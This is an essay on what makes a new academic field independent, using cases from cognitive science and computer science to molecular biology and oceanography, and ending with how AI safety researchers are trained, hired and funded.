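Longer histories will help only if they include research areas that failed. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a project that follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries. The project starts from the view, which Ben-David and Collins would have shared, that there are always more good ideas than resources to develop them. But if all 22 areas had grown into lasting fields, the data couldn't show which conditions separate success from failure. A fairer test might follow every scholarly society founded in, say, 1970, although it would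 still miss groups that broke up before founding one.

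## Whether hiring, degrees or journals make a field independent

Whether researchers count a new field as successful can depend on the measure they use. Nearly every large American university has a computer science department, which suggests that the field is a secure discipline. Yet in 2004 only 58.3 per cent of its teachers at American four-year institutions had their degree in the subject. Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others, has its own society, journal and degrees, but very few departments.

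### Who gets hired

The figure for computer science comes from a table in "Interdisciplinarity: A Critical Assessment", a 2009 research review by Jerry Jacobs and Scott Frickel. They used a federal survey of college teachers to compare the field each person taught with the field of that person's degree. The two matched for 92.3 per cent of teachers in sociology, 91.2 per cent in economics, 73.5 per cent in business and 68.8 per cent in communications.

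Jacobs and Frickel think the hiring figures for the old disciplines support Abbott. If a national job market keeps disciplines stable, sociology departments should hire almost only sociologists, and they do. The applied fields are evidence against him. Business, communications and computer science built departments across the country while filling many posts with people trained in other fields, so a field evidently doesn't need a closed job market to grow.

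These applied fields are too large to treat as exceptions. Brint (2002) estimates that the "practical arts", his name for subjects that prepare students for particular kinds of work, accounted for about 45 per cent of American bachelor's degrees in the 1960s and about 60 per cent by the end of the century. Abbott's account of hiring therefore best fits the part of the university that teaches a shrinking share of students.

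Abbott could answer that the applied fields are young and that their job markets will close in time. Jacobs (2013), in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, a talk to the National Research Council, similarly argues that interdisciplinary fields that get departments become steadily less willing to hire people without a degree in the field. The supply of computer scientists makes this plausible. American universities awarded only about 130 doctorates in computer science in 1971 but nearly 1,600 in 2009, so many people teaching it in 2004 had trained when few such degrees existed.

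If retirements were the whole explanation, the share of computer science teachers with a degree in the subject should have risen a good deal since then. Nobody can check this with the same survey, because the Department of Education has not repeated it since 2004. In 2022 Hunter Wapman and colleagues published in *Nature* a much larger study of American faculty hiring, but they mainly compared the universities where professors had trained, not the subjects of their doctorates.

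The survey also records only whether a professor's doctorate matches the department's field, not who controlled the hiring. If a computer science department appoints a mathematician because its professors admire her work on algorithms, the survey would count her as an outsider, even though only computer scientists made the decision. A demographer with a doctorate in sociology hired by a sociology department would count as a match, even if no demographer sat on the committee. The table is therefore good evidence about Turner's cartels, which depend on degrees with the right name, but weaker evidence about autonomy.

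### Degrees without posts

Universities have a reason to make room for fields that attract students. In *The Market Model and the Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, Brint, Proctor and colleagues (2012) tested how strong that reason is. They used the catalogues of 286 American colleges and universities to record which fields had a school, a department or a degree-granting programme between 1980 and 2000. They then ranked fields by their growth in the catalogues and compared this ranking with several others, including one by growth in degrees awarded.

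| Growth in the catalogues compared with | Fields compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in degrees awarded, 1980–2000 | 87 | 0.62 |
| Growth in median pay in related occupations, 1980–2000 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Growth in National Science Foundation spending, 1980–2000 | 20 | 0.21 |
| Growth in the value of gifts of $100,000 to $1 million, 1990–2000 | 22 | 0.57 |

A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The results for pay and for National Science Foundation spending were too weak to distinguish from chance. The number of library science units in the sample, for example, fell from 38 to 14 even though the median pay of librarians with a degree rose by about a quarter after inflation.

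The link with students is strong, but part of it may arise because new departments give students new subjects to choose. Brint and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared growth in degrees during the 1980s with growth of fields during the 1990s, the correlation was still 0.49. That makes it more likely that universities were responding to students, although a field popular in one decade may simply stay popular in the next.

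The bigger difficulty in judging independence is that the study counts a degree programme with no professors of its own the same way it counts a department. Such programmes can have very few courses or staff of their own. In *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*, Goldrick (2025) describes a cognitive science major that requires fourteen courses. Two of the required courses and about two of the optional ones exist specifically for cognitive science students, who take the rest in other departments. The programme has half a faculty post of its own. Goldrick, who teaches at Northwestern University, calls this a fact of life for programmes without a department.

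Students don't necessarily suffer from this. UC Berkeley's *Cognitive Science* (2021), the guide to its undergraduate programme, lists more than 40 affiliated professors from various departments, far more than a small new department could employ. But a psychology department normally hires psychologists for what they add to psychology. If one of the affiliated psychologists retires, the department may replace her with a specialist in mental illness who has no interest in the cognitive science major.

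Black studies, the study of the history, culture and social position of Black people, began with a demand for control over hiring. Fabio Rojas tells the story in *From Black Power to Black Studies* (2007). In November 1968 students at San Francisco State College went on strike for a Black studies department that would award its own degree and have the sole power to hire its professors. After more than four months the college agreed to a department but kept control over who worked in it, and its president refused to reappoint the sociologist Nathan Hare, who had planned the programme and was to lead it.

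Other universities soon set up programmes, though Rojas found that decades later fewer than one in ten four-year colleges offered a degree in Black studies. Many of the professors held joint appointments, so a history or English department also had a say in their careers. The field had no doctoral programme to train its own teachers until Temple University opened one in 1988. Rojas argues that programmes lasted longer when their leaders presented Black studies as scholarship that met the university's usual standards, and that it was harder for those built around political organising or community service to survive. Strategic management won its place in business schools in a similar way, but it also had a required course that guaranteed it students, which Black studies lacked.

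### When money is short

Brint and colleagues found that the growth of fields followed student demand most closely at the most prestigious institutions, where its correlation with growth in degrees was 0.57, compared with 0.41 at the least prestigious. They had expected the opposite, because colleges with less prestige can't afford to offer courses nobody wants. They suggest that richer institutions have the money to change direction. If so, students' preferences have less effect where money is already tight, and a popular new field at a struggling college may have to wait to expand.

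Low demand can endanger a department even when its field is well established. In 2023 West Virginia University, which faced a deficit of about $45 million, voted to drop 28 majors and 143 faculty posts. It closed its department of world languages but kept a few people to teach courses. Languages such as French have their own doctorates, journals and national job market, but these gave the department little protection. Such losses are consistent with Abbott's argument, which is about the discipline as a whole. A discipline can lose a department in one state and continue in others.

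However, a department can survive for years with little demand if someone in authority wants to keep it. Harvard founded its department of Afro-American studies in 1969, and by 1990 it had very few students and hardly any permanent professors. The university then recruited the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. to lead the department and paid for other prominent appointments, and students came afterward.

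A dean saves very little by abolishing a major that borrows its teachers, since psychologists and linguists will go on teaching the same courses to their own students. That may protect the major when budgets are cut. But its student numbers don't give it a strong claim to new posts, because the university already teaches those students without extra staff. This is an inference from how such programmes work, and a proper test would compare how such majors and full departments fare under the same budget cuts.

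Universities can also support a new field by opening a research centre, which is cheaper than giving the field posts. Jacobs and Frickel counted such centres for their review to show how much interdisciplinary work universities already supported. Jacobs later reported, using a commercial directory, that the 25 leading American research universities had more than 100 each on average. He counted 140 at Northwestern and 77 at Princeton from the universities' own websites. Pennsylvania State University had 21 for homeland security alone, on subjects from cybersecurity to protecting buildings against chemical and biological weapons.

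Few of these centres could become departments, and many don't last. Jacobs cites a finding by Roger Geiger and Creso Sá that Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years. Because centres can open and close so easily, their number is good evidence of what universities and funders are interested in, but very weak evidence of which fields will have jobs in twenty years.

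### A journal and a society

Cognitive science had most of what its founders thought a discipline needed. In the first issue of *Cognitive Science* in 1977, Allan Collins wrote that the founders were "just adding another trapping in the formation of a new discipline" (quoted in Goldstone, 2006, *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*). A society followed two years later. The founders hoped to combine psychology, linguistics, philosophy, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and anthropology into a single science of the mind, based largely on the idea that thinking is a form of computation.

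In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) investigated whether this had happened. Earlier studies had looked mainly at publications. Núñez and colleagues examined the departments where authors in the journal *Cognitive Science* worked and the citations linking it to other journals. To see how universities train people in the field, they also recorded the subjects in which professors in cognitive science departments had earned their doctorates and the courses that undergraduates had to take.

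*Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), a symposium paper by two of the study's authors and three of its critics, summarises the results. Most authors in the journal worked in psychology, and between 2000 and 2018 cognitive psychology journals became increasingly dominant among those it was linked to by citations. Only four departments awarded doctorates in cognitive science. A disproportionate share of their professors had trained in psychology, and the mix of other subjects varied considerably between departments. At the 33 North American institutions that offered a bachelor's degree in 2018, no course title was compulsory everywhere, and no programme clearly required anthropology.

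Goldrick reproduces a page of the study showing that only eight of the 33 programmes required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science, and seven required no such course.

Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had essentially absorbed the field. They thought this happened because researchers in other disciplines gradually lost interest in explaining the mind as a kind of computer, while cognitive psychologists, whose approach fitted that idea best, stayed. They didn't think psychologists had set out to take over. This kind of absorption is less dramatic than the contests Abbott describes, and a journal can do little to prevent it, because editors can't publish papers that anthropologists have stopped submitting.

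The study also contrasts cognitive science with mature fields, including computer science, where professors normally have a doctorate in the subject they teach. The survey that Jacobs and Frickel used makes this doubtful for computer science, at least across all four-year institutions in 2004. The contrast may have held at research universities, or become accurate by 2019. Either way, having many professors with doctorates in other subjects doesn't prove that a field has failed.

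### The replies from cognitive scientists

The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published eleven commentaries on the study. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, argued that the field doesn't need a single cohesive theory. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, objected that the criteria didn't reflect the field's true nature, and considered the field to be thriving in research and education. Andrea Bender used other measures of publications, found more disciplines represented, and was more hopeful about the place of anthropology.

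The critics have a good case on theory, since sociologists have no common theory either and sociology is still considered a discipline. There is also evidence that the journal *Cognitive Science* brought fields together. *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps* (2009) reports its "betweenness", which measures how often a journal lies on the shortest path of citations between two others. In 2004 *Cognitive Science* had the highest score of 164 related journals, at 30.3 per cent, followed by the *Annual Review of Psychology* at 5.1 per cent. The journals that cited *Cognitive Science* came from fields that otherwise had little connection with one another.

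But pluralism doesn't rebut the evidence about posts. A field may be right to have many theories and still have only four departments in which its students can earn a doctorate. A linguist can publish in *Cognitive Science*, reach readers in other disciplines, and learn a great deal from the psychologists she meets at its conferences. But those readers have no say in her career, and linguists in her own department will decide on her promotion.

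Cognitive science's success in bringing together researchers from different disciplines may have reduced the pressure to build departments, since people could take part without leaving their own disciplines. This is speculation, and the evidence fits the opposite explanation equally well, that researchers stayed in their disciplines because universities offered them so few posts elsewhere.

### Seventy-five journals with a prefix in common

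Nanotechnology, the design and study of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre, had far more journals than cognitive science, with more than 75 by 2013 according to Jacobs. He says a single interdisciplinary field was a reasonable hope when there were only a handful of journals, but by 2013 some analysts of publications thought nanotechnology was dividing into at least four fields, attached to biology, materials science, computing and physics.

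The philosopher of science Joachim Schummer had already questioned whether nanotechnology was a single field. In a 2004 article in *Scientometrics*, he used author affiliations from more than 600 papers published in nanotechnology journals in 2002 and 2003 to see which disciplines worked together. The papers as a whole came from many disciplines, but chemists mostly wrote with chemists and physicists with physicists, and he found no more collaboration between disciplines than in ordinary research. He concluded that nanotechnology consisted of several largely separate fields that shared little more than the prefix "nano".

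Schummer's method misses people who learn from another discipline without writing papers with its members. Jacobs reports on a sample of papers from the *Journal of Behavioral Finance*, where psychologists and economists study how investors behave. In that sample, 51 per cent had authors from more than one field. Among those published in 2012, 71 per cent cited work from both psychology and economics. Nanotechnologists may likewise have read more widely than their co-authorships suggest.

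Nanotechnology researchers would still have to read a great deal of each other's work to become one field. A chemist who makes tiny particles and a physicist who measures currents through single molecules can both publish in a nanotechnology journal, apply for a nanotechnology grant and call themselves nanotechnologists. But if neither can judge the other's students, they have no obvious reason to want a shared department. Even dozens of journals are therefore a poor sign that a field is independent.

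### Which control a field can do without

The table compares these cases with two from earlier. The outcomes in the last column are judgments based on the definitions used here, and some scholars in these fields would dispute them.

| Field in the United States | Who mainly chooses its professors | Degrees | Own journals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | Sociologists | At most universities | Yes | Discipline |
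| Computer science | Computer scientists, who in 2004 still had many colleagues trained elsewhere | At most universities | Yes | Discipline |
| Black studies | Its own departments at some universities, joint committees at others | At a minority of colleges | Yes | Interdiscipline with some departments |
| Cognitive science | Mostly psychologists, linguists and others | Dozens of majors, four doctoral departments | Yes | Interdiscipline, with psychology dominant |
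| Demography | Mostly sociologists | Very few | Yes | Interdiscipline |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly chemists, physicists and engineers | Few | Yes | Several specialties inside older disciplines |

Every field in the table has journals, but the outcomes differ, so journals are not enough to make a field independent. They may still be necessary, since hiring committees rely on the published record.

Cognitive science shows that degrees are not enough to make a field independent either. Degrees seem to matter mostly because having students to teach helps justify faculty posts, and the case is much stronger when the field's own professors teach the courses. A field may not need many undergraduates. Jacobs notes that linguistics and astronomy are common at research universities but rare at liberal arts colleges. Fields like these can train doctoral students and hire their own graduates without many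 majors, but they will have departments at fewer universities.

Control over appointments comes closest to being necessary. None of the fields that lack it has become a discipline, whereas computer scientists had it and could hire many people trained elsewhere without losing their independence. This result is partly true by definition, since a field whose members don't choose their colleagues isn't autonomous in the sense used here. But a field can control appointments without reserving them for its own graduates, at least in its first decades. Communications and computer science managed without enough doctorates of their own, so a new field may not need to wait for them before seeking departments.

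These cases don't show whether control over appointments is enough by itself. Sociology and computer science also have degrees, students and journals, and no field in the table has many posts and nothing else. The order of events is also uncertain. Communications and computer science acquired departments and students first and closed their hiring later, if at all. But two successful fields are too few to show that others could do the same, especially as both grew while employers outside universities wanted their graduates.

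## What outside money and outside employers do for a new field

A foundation or government agency can pay for a new field long before universities want to hire its members. American military money helped build computer science and artificial intelligence, for example, and Krishnan suggests that such fields can outlive their first purpose if they find other funders. Abbott's account of academic jobs is less encouraging, because if those jobs alone determine whether a field stays independent, a patron can only delay its absorption. On Turner's and Whitley's accounts, however, a field might last for decades without departments if outsiders pay for its results and its members still care about one another's opinions.

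Molecular biology, biochemistry and oceanography all benefited from Rockefeller money in the first half of the twentieth century. Molecular biologists received research grants, biochemists gained from large gifts to medical schools, and oceanographers got laboratories and a ship.

### Grants for particular projects

The Rockefeller charities paid for very little university research before 1930. They preferred to give a university a building or an endowment and let it decide what to study, partly because their officers feared being accused of dictating to scientists. The figures below come from Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), a history of the Rockefeller Foundation's later change of policy.

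| Rockefeller programme | Total | Spent directly on research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences, International Education Board, 1923–29 | $16 million | 1.6 per cent |
| Natural sciences in the United States, General Education Board, 1920s | $12.2 million | 1.1 per cent |
| Medical schools, 1914–32 | $28.1 million | $60,000 before 1929 |
| Natural sciences, Rockefeller Foundation, 1929–32 | $11.9 million | About 14 per cent |

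By the late 1920s, American universities had grown too large for the Rockefeller Foundation to influence them by paying for buildings. It decided to concentrate on research, and in 1932 it put Warren Weaver, a mathematical physicist from Wisconsin, in charge of its natural sciences program. Weaver believed that biologists could make much faster progress with the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. He had also hoped to make large grants to whole institutions, but the Depression cut the foundation's income, so he relied on grants for particular projects.

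A typical project grant paid about $6,700 a year for three years. It might fund a physicist and a biologist to work together, or an instrument such as Theodor Svedberg's ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that its large molecules separate. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. The universities paid for the research facilities, so he could support a lot of research without having to build any.

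This arrangement suited fields whose members already had posts. In 1938 Weaver called biophysics "an orphan subject", because able young physicists wouldn't enter a profession with so few permanent jobs. To establish biophysics, the foundation would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories and train recruits, which it was unwilling to do. So although Weaver cared little for the boundaries between disciplines, he put most of the money where disciplines had already created jobs.

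### How Caltech used the money

The Rockefeller Archive Center lists the California Institute of Technology among the main recipients. In 1932 the foundation gave the Caltech chemist Linus Pauling $20,000 over two years. He was then working out how atoms are arranged in crystals, many of them minerals. Weaver let him know that the foundation was more interested in biology, and Pauling turned to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1936 he and Charles Coryell showed that haemoglobin's magnetic properties change when it takes up oxygen, which gave chemists a new way to study how the protein works.

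Caltech used such grants for assistants, visiting researchers, equipment and joint work by its chemists and biologists. The largest came in 1948, when the Rockefeller Foundation promised $700,000 over seven years to Pauling's chemists and to the biologists under George Beadle, who had studied how genes control chemical reactions in a bread mould. But Caltech did not set up a separate department for the new field. Max Delbrück, a physicist who first came to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937, returned ten years later as a professor of biology.

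### How much did the patron shape the science?

Pauling's change of subject illustrates a patron's influence, but it is hard to say how typical he was. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) is more careful, describing Weaver as someone who chose which areas to develop but did not interfere with the research itself. Weaver didn't invent the programme, since geneticists and embryologists were already calling for more chemistry before he arrived.

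Some contemporaries thought that even choosing the areas was interference. When the trustees reviewed the programme in 1934, Simon Flexner, the head of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, warned that it would tempt scientists into subjects they cared about only because grants were available. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have such power over biology. Weaver admitted in 1936 that much of his money had so far paid for more research without changing the kind of research people did. He thought it had a deeper influence through a few projects, including Pauling's.

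Pnina Abir-Am went further in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*, arguing that the foundation had mainly helped physical scientists bring their instruments and authority into biology, and that historians had been too quick to treat this as the origin of molecular biology. Edward Yoxen replied in the same journal that the transfer of techniques may not have been so central to the programme. Abir-Am later described how the foundation had turned down a proposal for an institute in Cambridge where Joseph Needham and his colleagues would have studied how chemistry gives an embryo its shape. Such refusals are useful evidence because a list of grants can't show which kinds of biology failed to get support.

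Lily Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, gives the patron the largest role. She attributes molecular biology's rise to a systematic effort by leading scientists and their sponsors to direct biology towards a shared vision of science and society. Weaver's reports to the trustees give her view some support. In 1934 he asked whether genetics might one day allow people to "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could bring human behaviour under rational control.

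However, Weaver wrote this for trustees who were worried about unemployment and crime, one of whom wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime. Promising a "science of man" helped him protect a programme in basic biology. As the economy recovered, he spoke less of social benefits and moved towards chemistry, and in 1937 he handed hormone and sex research to another division with some relief. The foundation's social ambitions help explain why it chose biology, but they explain much less about what people did in the laboratories.

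Counting Nobel Prizes doesn't settle the dispute either. *A report on scientific branch creation* found that 15 of 18 winners in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 had received Rockefeller money, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. Weaver and his staff were evidently good at finding able people. But private foundations were the main funders of academic science in America before the war, so many able researchers would have received Rockefeller money even if it made little difference to their work.

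### Where the molecular biologists went

The foundation's programme in experimental biology ended in 1951, and Weaver planned its move into agriculture. The field didn't suffer much, because governments were already spending far more. The budget of the American National Institutes of Health, which pay for medical research, grew from about $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966. In Britain the chemist Max Perutz had lived on a Rockefeller grant while studying haemoglobin at Cambridge. In 1947 the Medical Research Council, a government body, set up a unit for him and John Kendrew that later became the Laboratory of Molecular Biology.

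Molecular biologists found posts in biology and biochemistry departments and in medical schools, but they did not always get on with their colleagues. James Watson joined Harvard's biology department in 1956, and the ant specialist E. O. Wilson recalled in his memoir *Naturalist* (1994) that Watson thought anyone who would hire an ecologist was out of his mind. In 1967 Harvard created a joint department for its molecular biologists and biochemists. Berkeley went further in the 1980s and reorganised about a dozen biology departments into a few larger ones, including one for molecular and cell biology.

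Biology departments absorbed these researchers in the sense that they hired most of them. But the newcomers soon helped decide whom to hire, and biologists in many other specialties learned to work with DNA and proteins. In public opinion research, by contrast, the methods spread but the specialists got few posts. Abbott's categories fit biology awkwardly because the older discipline kept its name and many of its departments, while the newcomers came to make a large share of the decisions.

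### Biochemists and the teaching of doctors

Biochemistry became a discipline earlier, and in America with much less research money. Kohler's *From Medical Chemistry to Biochemistry* (1982) compares its history in Germany, Britain and the United States. German chemists and physiologists led the world in the chemistry of living things in the late nineteenth century. Felix Hoppe-Seyler held a chair of physiological chemistry at Strasbourg from 1872 and founded a journal in 1877. But few other German universities created such chairs, partly because physiologists considered the subject part of their own and saw no reason to give it up.

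American researchers had done less to develop the subject, but a change at their medical schools opened jobs to them. In the nineteenth century, a medical school's chemistry teacher spent much of his time on elementary chemistry. Around 1900 reformers began to insist that students learn this in college before they applied. Medical schools could then use their existing chemistry posts and teaching hours for the chemistry of digestion, blood and urine. Russell Chittenden at Yale had been training people in this subject. As other schools adopted the new entry requirement, his students and others with similar training could apply for these posts.

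British biochemists depended more on particular supporters. The physiologist Michael Foster brought Frederick Gowland Hopkins to Cambridge in 1898 to teach the chemical side of physiology, and Hopkins became professor of biochemistry in 1914. In the early 1920s the trustees of Sir William Dunn, a banker and merchant, gave about £210,000 for an institute under Hopkins. The institute became one of the best places in the world to study biochemistry, but few British universities had anything like it. Such an endowment has the advantage that the patron can't easily take it back.

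Kohler's comparison suggests that teaching posts did more than research money to turn biochemistry into a discipline. German biochemists had support for research. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran research institutes outside the universities, employed Otto Warburg, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid to build his institute in Berlin. He won a Nobel Prize in 1931, while biochemistry was still a minor subject at most German universities. But American universities were also expanding, and their physiologists had less power to keep a new subject out, so a comparison of three countries can't show how much of the difference came from medical teaching.

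The Rockefeller gifts of $28.1 million, a large sum, helped American medical schools, but almost all of the money went into buildings and endowments, and many of the biochemistry posts existed before most of it arrived. When the foundation ended its older general programmes in the 1930s, the medical schools still needed biochemistry professors because they had to teach the subject to every student.

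The jobs that medical schools gave biochemists also influenced what they studied. Many Americans worked on methods for analysing blood and urine, which doctors could use, and paid less attention to what happens inside cells. Research grants later changed what some biochemists did in these jobs. When Weaver began to support biochemistry in the 1930s, he largely passed over the discipline's older American leaders and funded chemists, physicists and physiologists. Kohler finds that by the end of the decade a new generation of biochemists had emerged, many of them from this programme, who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

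### Oceanographers and their ships

Turner (2017), in *Knowledge Formations*, uses oceanography as his example of a field that can manage without many students. He points out that producing knowledge and training the people who will carry it on often happen in separate institutions, and that the modern research university is unusual in combining them. An oceanographic institute can leave most of the training to universities, but it needs a ship, which may cost more than many departments spend in years, and a funder willing to pay for knowledge about the sea.

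The ship also gives people from different disciplines a reason to work together. *The rise of interdisciplinary oceanography* (Powell, 2008) describes projects in the 1980s on the rings of warm or cold water that break away from the Gulf Stream. Physical oceanographers wanted to know how the rings moved, and biologists wanted to know what lived in them. Each group needed the other to fully understand a ring, and both could take their measurements on the same voyage.

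Between 1929 and 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation spent $3.14 million on marine biology and oceanography, more than a quarter of its budget for the natural sciences. Some of this money went to founding the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts in 1930 and paying for its laboratory and ship, the *Atlantis*. Weaver's programme later largely excluded the physics of the sea, and the trustees ended their support for earth science in 1934. Woods Hole kept its building, ship and endowment, but in the 1930s it was still busy mainly in summer.

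Oceanography was a small field until the Second World War, when the US Navy paid oceanographers to map the layers of warm and cold water that bend sound and can hide a submarine from sonar. The Navy kept funding them after the war through the Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution hired physicists, chemists, geologists and biologists with doctorates from elsewhere. It had no degree programme of its own until 1968, when it began to award doctorates jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

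Woods Hole lasted nearly forty years without granting degrees, which is strong evidence that a field doesn't need its own students to survive. Genetic toxicology also lasted with hardly any departments, because its researchers could find jobs in government and industry. But Woods Hole relied on universities to train its staff, and by the 1960s several American universities had graduate departments of oceanography, some of which had grown with Navy money. Oceanography therefore had some academic jobs, although it never depended on large numbers of undergraduates.

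The Navy funded oceanography generously but expected a lot in return. Naomi Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* (2021) that its money helped oceanographers learn a great deal about currents, temperature and the sea floor, but that they learned much less about the ocean as a habitat. In 1969 Congress told the armed forces to pay only for research with a direct military use. The National Science Foundation, which supports civilian research, took on more of the cost, so oceanographers had to persuade different officials. They still had ships, and from the early 1970s the universities and institutes that ran them coordinated their use.

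### When the patron leaves

None of these fields went long without funding after the Rockefeller Foundation moved its money elsewhere. The National Institutes of Health paid for molecular biology, medical schools needed people to teach biochemistry, and the Navy funded research that could help it find submarines. These cases show that a field can replace its first funder, but not what happens when nobody else is willing to pay. That possibility is more worrying for fields that rely heavily on one funder, as AI safety has relied on the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

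Oceanographers kept an institute going for decades with outside money and almost no students. Patrons can therefore do more than delay a field's absorption, which counts against the strongest version of the argument from academic jobs. But molecular biologists and biochemists gained control over appointments only when universities gave them permanent posts. Project grants alone would probably not have given them that control, judging by Weaver's own doubts about biophysics. A patron who wants a field to have departments may need to pay for professorships or find a group of students who need courses in it.

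Historians chose to write about these three fields partly because all three succeeded. The fields were also unusually lucky in their timing, because American government spending on science grew enormously just as the foundation turned to other subjects. Cybernetics was less fortunate, since its patron paid for conferences but not for a network of university posts.

A fairer test would cover every field a patron considered, including those it decided not to support. Weaver's first plan, in 1932, included earth science (the physics and chemistry of the earth and atmosphere) and colloid chemistry (the study of tiny particles dispersed in another substance). The foundation's president removed colloid chemistry before the plan reached the trustees, and earth science received only a few small grants. Colloid chemists mostly remained in chemistry departments. Earth scientists prospered after the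 Second World War, when oil companies and the armed forces wanted their knowledge, so losing an early patron may matter less than having an employer later.

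## Who trains, hires and pays AI safety researchers

Like oceanographers, AI safety researchers have employers outside universities, and some have worked for several kinds. Paul Christiano worked at the company OpenAI, then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. By late 2025 he was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, uses his career as one example of how closely the field's employers are connected.

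### How many people work on AI safety?

Nobody has a reliable count of people working on AI safety. One person estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400. He searched the web for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and judged how many of their staff to include. His entries, added together, place about a fifth of the technical researchers in university groups and more than half at non-profits and start-ups.

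This method misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't advertise it. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the estimate counted ten technical staff at the centre when it had about eighteen, and left out many Chinese groups. The estimate also overcounted in places. It included one non-profit twice, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought only about a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects.

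The largest AI companies don't publish figures on their safety staff. They also declined to give any to the columnist Parmy Olson, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to look for these staff in LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or just over 3 per cent. Mint published the results in March 2026 in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

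OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said this was too low but again gave no numbers. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff there, whereas the estimate from six months earlier counted 40 technical researchers. Growth may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai also searched more widely, including people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in schemes that reward people for reporting faults. The figure of 1,100 is probably too low, but it is still the better guide to the whole field because it covers every kind of employer.

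### Professors without a department

No university appears to have a department of AI safety, and professors who study it usually work in computer science. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre in 2016, is a computer scientist, and David Krueger, another prominent safety researcher, is a professor of AI at the University of Montreal. Centres rarely control which professors a university hires, so Berkeley could one day replace Russell with a computer scientist who has no interest in safety.

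The nearest equivalent to an AI safety department may be the University at Buffalo's new Department of AI and Society, which has a $5 million grant from New York State (University at Buffalo, 2026). The department supports seven degrees that combine AI with other subjects, such as communication and geospatial analysis. The degrees had 30 students in their first year, and by February 2026 the university had admitted nearly 200 for the following autumn. A university can evidently create a department close to AI safety when students want the courses and a government helps to pay, though this one's subject is so broad that a researcher who studies whether models deceive their supervisors might not fit in.

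At least one doctoral degree is named for the field. The University of York describes its SAINTS centre as Britain's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to AI safety. Students learn how to check that increasingly autonomous systems remain safe as they and their surroundings change, drawing on subjects including engineering, law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences. Britain's public research funder pays for the programme, and students who qualify for home fees receive a tax-free stipend of about £31,000.

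The University of York says its PhD in Safe AI will prepare graduates for safety jobs and for work with regulators. This training seems closer to the engineering that makes aircraft and medical equipment safe than to much of the alignment research at AI companies. One university's degree doesn't make the subject a discipline by Turner's test.

Master's degrees named for AI safety seem to be even rarer. The organisers of a course on AI evaluation, which measures what models can do and what risks they pose, hope it will lead to the first master's degree in the subject. Other new degrees cover related topics. In *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*, Lee and Singleton describe a course in AI, economics and policy that Imperial's business school and computing department will teach together. Its graduates could as easily advise banks as work on AI governance.

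### Training through fellowships

Many people enter AI safety through research fellowships that last a few months. The best known is MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to MATS, the groups that took fellows included Anthropic's alignment team, several non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

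MATS offered each summer fellow a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, it advertises a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing allowance, so the allowance is now larger than the stipend.

Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows slower recent growth. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth about two years later, in summer 2026, with two declines in between. Both accounts can be right if most of the growth came earlier and Transformer's figure includes people who never finished applying. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage.

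For the tenth cohort, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest, about 600 of whom went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. In the track for experimental research, an applicant's score was

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

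Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical part. MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 if her experience was adjacent to the projects she had chosen, and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone who scored 80 on all three parts before this adjustment would get 80 overall if her research was directly relevant, but 64 if it was distant.

In a later call for applications, MATS said it was looking for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Under the summer's formula, though, a researcher from a distant field would have needed much better scores on other criteria to get in. So MATS operates outside universities but selects partly for skills that machine learning researchers teach there. Some people in the field think MATS now trains too many capable engineers who have thought little about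 the risks.

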